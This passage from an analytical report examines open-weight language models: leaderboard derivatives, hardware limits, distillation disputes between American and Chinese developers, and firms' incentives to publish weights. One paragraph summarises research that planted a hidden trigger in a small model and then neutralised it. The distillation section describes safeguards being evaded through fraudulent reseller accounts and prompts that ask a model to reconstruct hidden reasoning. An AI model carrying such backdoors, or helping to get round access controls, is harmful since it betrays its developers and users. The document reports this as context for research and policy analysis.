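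In every class, the best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, though their advantage shrank as model size increased. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have already brought large official models close to what is attainable. They conclude that how capable open-weight models are in practice depends on the community as well as the original release.

However, the comparison gave the derivatives more than nine times as many chances to produce a high score. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and ten derivatives are as good as their original, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If their scores were independent, the best of the ten would on average score about 3.4 points above 50%, and the best of a hundred about 5.6. But models from the same base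 tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which makes the effect smaller.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on fourteen benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random samples of the questions and ranking the models again. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 competing entries, the estimate was 0.9 points, more than the typical margin by which a new model took first place in 2025. Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many questions.

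Developers can make the bias worse by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed in a simulation that this can put a weaker family of models ahead of a stronger one. Some derivatives may also have learned from the test questions or similar data, and Xu and colleagues' method does not correct for this.

The winner's curse could also explain part of the pattern across sizes. Small models cost less to fine-tune, so they probably attract more attempts, and the more attempts there are, the more luck raises the best result. The number of attempts varies even between similar models. Jin and colleagues found 287 derivatives of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but 33 of the comparable Qwen2.

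Even so, derivatives probably do improve on some official models. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a particular task, and a developer cannot optimise one release for every use. The size of the improvement is uncertain. A fairer test would choose the best derivatives on one set of questions and score them on another.

### Models too large for most people

The leaderboard data ends in March 2025, before open-weight models with a trillion or more parameters became common. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which the formula puts at 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits and 1.4 terabytes at four. Moonshot has already applied the fourfold compression that made LLaMA manageable at home, but the download is somewhat larger than 1.4 terabytes because it includes the scales and keeps some weights at higher precision.

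K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its weights belong to separate groups called experts. It uses only 16 of its 896 experts for any one token, so each token takes much less computation than the model's size suggests. But a computer has to keep all the experts available in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough to run K3. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips fall about 25 gigabytes short, according to the cloud company Spheron, and the vLLM team puts the minimum at sixteen. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, Tom's Hardware reported.

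Hobbyists can compress a model further or accept lower speed. CraftRigs, a website about home hardware, lists a version of the earlier Kimi K2.5 compressed to 1.8 bits per weight, which reduces it to 240 gigabytes. The same compression would bring K3 to about 630 gigabytes, still far more memory than most home computers have. A Hugging Face user's post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes using second-hand servers with ordinary memory, which would be much cheaper than new GPUs but far slower.

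Retraining K3 is harder still. A common way of training all of a model's weights takes about sixteen bytes of memory per weight, or roughly 45 terabytes for K3. LoRA avoids most of this, but the computer must still load the frozen weights. Memory is a bigger obstacle than software, since the program Miles supported further training of K3 on the day K3 was released, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

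Moonshot, which has the necessary hardware, published its own derivative of K3 in November 2026. The new model, K3.1 Pro, received further training in hundreds of subject areas, as 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents, its estimated advantage over the average model was 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for K3. Moonshot achieved this without training a new base model, but few outsiders could have done the same.

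Most people use much smaller models. The mean size of a model downloaded from Hugging Face rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 to 406 million. A few very large models pull up the mean, and many small models for tasks such as classifying text keep the median low.

Users with less hardware have to use weaker models. Mozilla compared the best model for each level of equipment on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into a single score. The best model for one server scored ten points below the top, and the best for one GPU scored 23 points below. On the same index, the best open model was only three points behind the best closed one. Mozilla presumably meant a more ordinary server than one with eight B300 chips, since K3 fits on that.

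In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge of using open models, 18% had difficulty fine-tuning or customising them, and 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Hosting companies can solve the cost problem, but a user who wants to change a large model's weights may still need expensive hardware.

### What flows back to closed developers

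Outside contributors mostly add tools, adaptations and ways to run a model more cheaply. They rarely train new base models near the frontier, because few have the computing power and data. Some well-equipped research projects are exceptions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open-source model with 375 billion parameters that, on its release, ranked first or second among open-weight models on most programming and agent tests. It was further behind the closed models in advanced science.

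Closed developers can use some of this work directly. The licences of vLLM and llama.cpp let any company copy their code, and published methods for quantisation or faster processing can work on secret weights too. But a closed developer cannot add a Llama adapter to its own model, because the adapter's numbers only work with Llama's weights. It would have to make its own version using the training data or the method. Open developers also use ideas from closed ones, such as LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft invented.

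Research on small open models may also help the makers of large closed ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, then found a change to the model's internal calculations that stopped it from responding to the trigger. By translating this change for two larger models, they reduced those models' response to the trigger from almost 100% to under 5%. The larger models had only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models hundreds of times that size.

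Closed developers publish little about how they build their products, so it is difficult to tell how much they take from the open community. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention open models, including Chinese ones, in their papers. This suggests that the companies study these models, but it does not show that anything from them reached a commercial product.

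## How closed models feed open ones through their outputs

An open model can be trained on the answers that a closed developer sells, a practice called distillation. In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of building some of the best open-weight models this way.

### How distillation works

The developer of the weaker model (the student) writes prompts, takes them from public collections or has a model generate them. It sends the prompts to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It then discards refusals and duplicates, checks mathematical answers against known solutions and runs code to see whether it works. Many developers request several answers to each prompt and keep only those that pass these checks, a method called rejection sampling.

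The student then trains on the answers that remain. At each step in an answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely, by reducing this error:

error = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The error is 1.61 if the student gave that token a probability of 20%, and 0.51 if it gave 60%. This is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), except that a model wrote the examples.

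Early distillation methods also used the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens, which show what alternatives were nearly as likely. A paid service usually returns only the text. Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate every probability, so each answer from an open-weight model can provide more information for training the student.

A closed model can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies using its model Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for this purpose. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so the grades could serve as the reward.

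### Alpaca and the imitation of style

Alpaca, a Stanford model from March 2023, showed how cheap distillation could be. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate similar tasks and answer them, which produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, team members preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

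That result made Alpaca look almost as capable as the model that generated its training data. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On standard benchmarks, however, fine-tuning brought the models little or no closer to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The models had copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and the raters often missed their factual errors. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

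The amounts of data help explain this. The smallest LLaMA was trained on about a trillion tokens of text, while Alpaca's examples came to a few million. A few million tokens can teach a model to answer questions instead of continuing them, but they can't add much knowledge. Training a model to state facts it hasn't learned may even teach it to make things up.

### Why worked solutions transfer better

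Later researchers got better results by collecting explanations as well as answers. In June 2023 Microsoft announced Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on millions of step-by-step explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. It scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but well below GPT-4.

DeepSeek provided a more direct test in January 2025, when it published R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's working. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same base model with reinforcement learning alone, the model solved only 47%.

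So distillation can transfer real ability, at least in mathematics, where the student can learn a method from worked solutions and the developer can check the answers. This is consistent with the 2023 study, whose imitation models also improved on the tasks their data covered. But DeepSeek first had to produce R1's skill, which it did with reinforcement learning on a much larger model. It concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

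In distillation, a smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on Ai2's Olmo, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the open projects OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers.

### What American companies report

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported large-scale attempts to distil their models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare reported.

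Anthropic gave the most detail. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said these Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests across many accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, of another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

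Anthropic published further counts in September. They cover different lengths of time, so daily averages make them easier to compare. The totals below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
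| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. If it made at most 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, it must have made more than 120 million in July alone. Either its traffic rose that much or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

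A single training example can also span many exchanges, since an agent may exchange dozens of messages with a model while completing one programming task. At 50 exchanges per task, Moonshot's 3.4 million in the February complaint would amount to 68,000 tasks. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning dataset at around a million prompts and considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have had much effect. MiniMax's 13 million could have mattered more.

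These counts rest on Anthropic's private records, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the complaint to argue for tighter limits on chip exports to China. But its evidence about who sent the requests is fairly specific. It reports tracing accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matching others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is easier to explain as data collection than as ordinary use.

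There is much less evidence about what happened to the answers. Anthropic can see requests to its own service, but not which answers a competitor kept, whether they went into a released model, or how much they improved it.

### The accusation against Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot announced K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of building it by distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model. He also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

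*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply to the accusation from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He said that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. The article also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". Some of them argued that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property because copyright does not cover a model's output. Even if they are right, a company that distils a closed model may still be breaking the terms it agreed to.

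Xian's argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the American government forced it off the market three days later. The July date is when it returned. Moonshot could also have trained K3's base model over the preceding months and added Fable's answers only during fine-tuning.

Still, the timing makes a large effect unlikely. Fable 5 was on public sale for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot announced K3. Lambert thinks it probably had no influence as a teacher, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers only starts a long process in which the developer must also generate and filter more data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, had suggested that Chinese developers distil the strongest models during reinforcement learning. Lambert replies that they could not afford to use Fable that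 way and that the grades a model gives are too unreliable to help much.

According to Fortune, Fable costs 50 dollars per million tokens of output. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would therefore cost 500,000 dollars, which a company like Moonshot could pay. Reinforcement learning can take many more attempts than that, each of which needs a grade.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but this doesn't establish that the data reached K3. The claim that Moonshot collected answers from other Claude models is better supported, since Anthropic had complained of it five months before K3 appeared.

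China's government rejected the accusation too. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the spokesperson said that it had no factual or legal basis, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, did use the earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune. But Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it.

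In response, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed the ban and shared an industry letter that defended distillation as a common technique. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposed a ban but wanted the government to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Forlini (2026) observed in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the people who spoke out on the ban have money at stake. Open models create customers for Nvidia's chips but compete with Anthropic's models.

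### How much open models depend on distillation

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of open models' progress comes from distilling closed ones. In September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. But the number of exchanges with a closed model doesn't measure how much better the resulting model became. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot over the same three months, yet Moonshot's model was the one that alarmed Washington.

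In an earlier White House memo, written in April, Kratsios made the more modest claim that distillation does not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but lets foreign companies sell similar ones more cheaply, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Lambert believes that distillation's contribution is shrinking, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He thinks distillation helps most when developers enter fields where they are far behind, such as research-level physics. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation among several ways laboratories copy each advance, along with reverse engineering.

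A controlled experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train two copies of the same base model with the same prompts and computing budget. One copy would use a closed model's answers, and the other would use answers from open models or the developer's own. Testing both on new questions would give the share of the improvement that depends on the closed model:

share = (score with − score without) ÷ (score with − starting score)

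Suppose the base model scores 40, the copy trained on the closed model's answers scores 60, and the copy trained on open models' answers scores 55. Distillation from the closed model then accounts for 5 of the 20 points gained. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether that share falls as developers add reinforcement learning. The experiment could still underestimate closed models' total contribution, because the open models' training data and the web pages used to train the base model may include text from closed models.

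Zhipu may offer a rough substitute for such an experiment. It missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next large model. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better defences against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Zhipu relied on closed models enough that losing them disrupted its schedule. But the claim comes from a single anonymous source, and the size of GLM-5.5, about four times that of the model behind GLM-5.4, could also have caused delays. New American limits on overseas computing, in force since 19 November, will make any further delay harder to interpret. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 in November, so its progress had not stopped.

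### How closed developers respond

The terms of use for closed models generally forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. OpenAI's terms already included this ban in 2023, which was one reason the Stanford team restricted Alpaca to non-commercial use. Such terms deter universities and established companies more than they deter a foreign competitor using false names. Banning accounts also has limited effect, since one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced the ones it lost.

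Hiding a model's reasoning gives further protection against copying. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Competitors could still collect the answers, but not the full steps that make them so useful for training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek tried to get around this problem by giving Claude finished answers and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too.

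Anthropic strengthened its defences during 2026. It reported that by October distillers could collect 90 to 99% less data from its platform and were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. EconoTimes reported that the filters blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, though some customers had to change their software. These early figures cover only Anthropic, and distillers might replace some of the lost data with another company's outputs.

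Some defences affect open developers who have done nothing wrong. Fable 5 launched with new filters for distillation, cybersecurity and biology. It also silently gave worse answers to some requests, and Lambert objected that users could no longer trust such a model. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would openly move people who asked for help training frontier language models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Under that policy, a university group building an open model gets less help from Fable 5 even if it never trains on the answers.

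A closed developer can also withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Outsiders then have no outputs to collect. They may still learn from a published description of what the model can do, but they have to work out the method themselves.

These measures make open-weight models more attractive as teachers. Kimi and GLM users can record all of a model's reasoning and calculate its token probabilities, and nobody can ban their accounts. If one developer distils a closed model and publishes the result, others can distil that copy without contacting the closed developer.

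## Why companies publish weights, and why some stop

A company that publishes a model's weights gives competitors free use of something that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Publishing can still be worthwhile if it helps the company sell another product, improve its technology or win users. This trade-off changes as models improve, and several companies have changed their policy more than once. Meta kept its main new model closed in April 2026, then returned to open weights that August.

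### What a company can gain

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron. When more people run their own models, demand for chips rises, so Nvidia can profit without charging for the models. A cloud company can give away a model and rent out the computers to run it. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and a better model can improve the apps that carry the adverts. In 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of building AI into "every single one of our products" and did not expect much early revenue from LLaMA itself.

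Publishing weights can also bring a company free improvements. After Moonshot released K3, an outside programmer sped up part of the code that runs it, and Moonshot could use the faster code.

Companies that have fallen behind have less to lose by publishing weights, because few customers would pay for their models anyway. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

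Openness can also help companies recruit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that publishing gives a company cultural appeal.

Some people also believe in openness on principle. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg warned against a few companies, institutions or governments controlling advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He may well believe this, but the argument also suits a company whose competitors sell closed models. Ai2 is a clearer case of conviction because it is a non-profit and publishes even its training data.

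### Habibi's model of the decision

Habibi, who estimated LLaMA's effect on research, also built a mathematical model of a firm deciding whether to publish its weights. The firm chooses between improving faster with outsiders' help and earning licence income now.

The model places software producers along a line from 0 to 1, starting with those that have the most use for a language model. The firm owns every producer from 0 to m, so m measures its size. It has a new language model of quality q, at least as good as the best open one. A producer at position x earns:

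profit = e^(−γx) × (q × k)^α − k − P

k is the producer's spending on computing, and P is the price of access to the language model, which is zero for an open model. The constant γ sets how quickly the model's usefulness falls along the line. Because α is less than 1, each extra unit of computing adds less revenue than the one before.

Using a language model also improves it. If the firm publishes, its model's quality in the next period will be:

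next q = q + ψ × (the firm's computing) + φ × (outsiders' computing)

The constants ψ and φ measure how well each group turns computing into improvements. If the firm keeps its model closed, it loses the last term but can charge outsiders for access. Outsiders who find the price too high use the existing open model instead, and their work improves that model.

The firm compares the total value of each choice, counting next period's value at 90% of today's:

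value if open = profit from its own products + 0.9 × next period's value if open

value if closed = profit from its own products + licence income + 0.9 × (the higher of next period's two values)

The second formula takes the higher value because a firm that stays closed can still publish later, while publication is permanent.

Habibi proves that if publishing and staying closed are worth the same to the firm at some level of quality, the firm publishes below that level and stays closed above it. Customers pay only for what the closed model does better than the free one, so licence income grows with the closed model's lead.

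A simplified one-year example with invented numbers shows the switch. Suppose each point of model quality earns the firm 1 million dollars a year through its own products, and outsiders would add 8 points by next year if the firm published its weights. Discounted by 10%, that gain is worth 7.2 million dollars today. If the firm stays closed, it earns 1 million dollars in licence fees for each point of its lead over the best open model.

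| Lead over best open model | Gain from publishing | Licence income if closed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | $7.2 million | $3 million | Publish |
| 7 points | $7.2 million | $7 million | Publish |
| 12 points | $7.2 million | $12 million | Keep closed |

If a competitor publishes a model that cuts the 12-point lead to 6, licence income falls to $6 million and publishing becomes the better choice again.

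In Habibi's model, a closed firm charges less than the price that would bring in the most money immediately, because customers who leave would help improve the open competitor. A firm slightly ahead gains from a productive open community that could improve its model, while a firm far ahead prefers a weak one and so has a commercial reason to lobby for limits on open models. It might also support limits out of sincere concern about safety, so its position alone does not reveal its motive.

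### Why medium-sized firms publish most

The model predicts that a firm becomes more willing to publish, then less willing, as its share of the products that could use a language model grows.

A small firm has few products of its own that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers licence income to publishing. A larger firm gains more from each improvement and will publish even with a bigger lead. But a firm that owns most of the possible uses does most of the improving itself, and the few remaining outsiders can add little. Publishing should also lose it little licence income, since it has few outsiders to charge, but in Habibi's simulations the loss of outside help matters more.

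Habibi chose the numbers in these simulations for illustration, so the simulations cannot show how large a firm must be before it becomes less willing to publish. Patent applications suggest that even the largest technology companies cover only part of the market. IBM had the most applications involving text generation between 2019 and 2023, but they covered only about 25% of the technical categories in which such applications appeared. Microsoft's applications covered 12%.

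### Evidence from 86 language models

To test the theory, Habibi collected 86 language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared each with the score of the best open model available when the model came out. If a model led by 10 points out of 100, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Once Habibi accounted for the lead, the model's absolute score made almost no difference.

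For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than universities and non-profits. Large technology companies were 21 points more likely to publish than other for-profit firms, which made them about as open as the non-profits. However, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 3 to 39 points, and the large-company group contains only Google, Meta and Microsoft. The result therefore offers some support for the rising side of the inverted U, but none for the falling side.

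Better models may also be less likely to be open because of the policies of individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made some of the strongest models in this period and kept them closed, citing safety among their reasons. If they would have done so even without licence income, the data would show the same pattern. Habibi's calculation adjusts for the type of developer but not for the policies of individual companies.

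### Meta's changes of course

Meta had released the weights of its main language models for years, but it withheld those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights, though Meta had withheld other models, such as the speech generator Voicebox in 2023. The article reported that Muse Spark was closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This fits Habibi's theory, since Meta stopped publishing weights when it had a stronger model to protect.

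Licence income is a weaker explanation for Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark's weights. At first, Meta offered the model through its own apps and gave only selected users access to an API. According to Fortune (2026), this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta hoped to publish the weights of later versions, so it may just have wanted to leave itself the choice.

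Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a personal computer, under the permissive Apache licence. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched the next version in September, it would not say whether it would release that version's weights too.

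In mid-October Meta launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and a few days later published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open was probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta kept its promise only after it had launched a better model.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Habibi's theory also predicts that a company would keep its strongest model closed and publish a weaker one, so one cannot tell from Meta's choice whether money or safety mattered more.

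Meta published Muse Spark Open even though it is weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were already free to download. This is hard to explain with Habibi's model, in which nobody would use the weaker model and Meta would gain nothing by publishing it. But users do not treat all open models as interchangeable. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. For a customer that avoids Chinese models, Muse Spark Open may be the best open model available.

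Meta can also earn money from the model after publishing it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms". Lambert reports that companies with revenue above 20 million dollars a month need a separate agreement to use the model in their products. This type of licence, which Moonshot also uses for K3, lets a developer publish the weights and still charge large companies, although Habibi assumes that published models earn no licence income. It is uncertain how much a developer can collect, because few companies have obeyed similar demands to display a model's name on their products, and no court has tested Meta's licence.

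Kitson also links the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption is a weak incentive to release a large model like Muse Spark Open, because it does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Meta's commercial restrictions might disqualify the model anyway. Muse Glimmer is a better candidate for the exemption.

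### Alibaba's largest models

Alibaba had published more than 460 models by August 2026, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. But for years it kept the strongest Qwen models, sold as Max, for paying customers.

In early 2026 Alibaba kept more of its models proprietary. Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* listed three new ones: one for images, one for audio and video, and one for programming. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that managers had pressed the head of the Qwen team over the resources spent on open models, especially after competitors overtook Qwen in programming. A person familiar with the company's strategy said open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Customers who download a model can run it on another company's computers, so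 releasing it openly does not guarantee more cloud sales.

Alibaba continued to publish smaller models but kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. It also began charging for its programming tool, Qwen Code. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, interpreted these changes as Alibaba choosing revenue over reach.

Alibaba then reversed course on 3 August 2026, when it launched Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights the following week. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) links the decision to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, which had shown that open models could win a distinct market. Alibaba still sells access to the model, charging overseas users $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for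 global developers* (Zhang, 2026).

Habibi's theory offers another explanation. Moonshot had published K3 a week earlier, which left Alibaba with little or no lead over the best open model. In one web programming ranking, Qwen3.8-Max started with 1,667 points to K3's 1,675, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Customers had less reason to pay for a closed Qwen when a similar model was free. The timing fits, but none of these reports shows that K3 caused the decision, and Alibaba may have made it before the K3 weights came out.

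### OpenAI and the smaller developers

OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 but kept its much stronger successor, GPT-3, closed. Habibi cites this as an example of a company becoming less open as its lead grows. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That August, OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. By publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI could compete with DeepSeek for developers without giving away its best product.

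Nvidia is harder to fit into the theory. Only one of its 1,851 patent applications in Habibi's data involved text generation. By that crude measure, Nvidia is a small firm and should prefer to keep its models closed. It publishes Nemotron because it can profit from selling chips, a motive the theory leaves out.

Thinking Machines, the American start-up behind the open-weight model Inkling, has few products that would benefit from outside improvements. But it sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models, so it can earn money when customers adapt Inkling. Moonshot and DeepSeek also have few products compared with Meta or Google, yet they publish some of the strongest open models. Whether a company publishes weights therefore seems to depend less on its size than on its lead over competitors and what else it has to sell.

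DeepSeek's price rise of August 2026 shows that a company can charge more for hosting a model without withdrawing its weights. That month, BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) still listed DeepSeek's V4-Flash among the leading Chinese open-weight models. Many customers would rather pay the developer to host an open model than run it themselves, although the theory treats such a model as free to use. Other hosts can offer the same model, which limits how far DeepSeek can raise its prices.

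By late 2026, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Google each had both open-weight and closed models, while Anthropic published no weights:

| Company | Examples with open weights | Examples kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Max |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemma, a family of smaller models | Gemini 4 |
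| Anthropic | None | Claude |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | No comparable flagship |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | No comparable flagship |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | No comparable flagship |

### Export controls and openness in China

Another reason for Chinese companies to publish weights is that their government encourages it. Jin and colleagues traced this policy to the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, which promoted open and collaborative innovation. The five-year plan that began in 2021 supported open-source communities, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at a conference on AI.

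The documents connect openness with attracting more developers, setting common technical standards, and depending less on foreign technology. The last aim became more urgent after the United States began limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Open models can help a country under such restrictions because companies can run them on whatever hardware they have, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Huawei had already done something similar by developing an open operating system, OpenHarmony, after it lost access to parts of Google's Android system.

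To see whether developers reacted to American policy, Jin and colleagues counted how often people copied, or forked, projects on GitHub. They looked at the weeks around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared each week with the one before the event, and language-model projects with unrelated software.

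Around these events, language-model projects in the group associated with China gained about 14 extra forks (copies) a week per 100 projects (0.143 per project), compared with about one (0.012 per project) in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls.

These figures show an association but do not establish that American policy caused the rise, partly because Jin and colleagues did not know where the developers were. They assigned every fork up to and including hour 17 of the day to China, and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, China's share covers 18 of the 24 hours, including the European working day and the morning in New York. A worldwide increase spread evenly across the day would then have made the "Chinese" rise three times the American one. The actual ratio was about twelve, so the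 method of assigning forks cannot easily explain the whole gap, but many of the forks counted as Chinese probably came from elsewhere.

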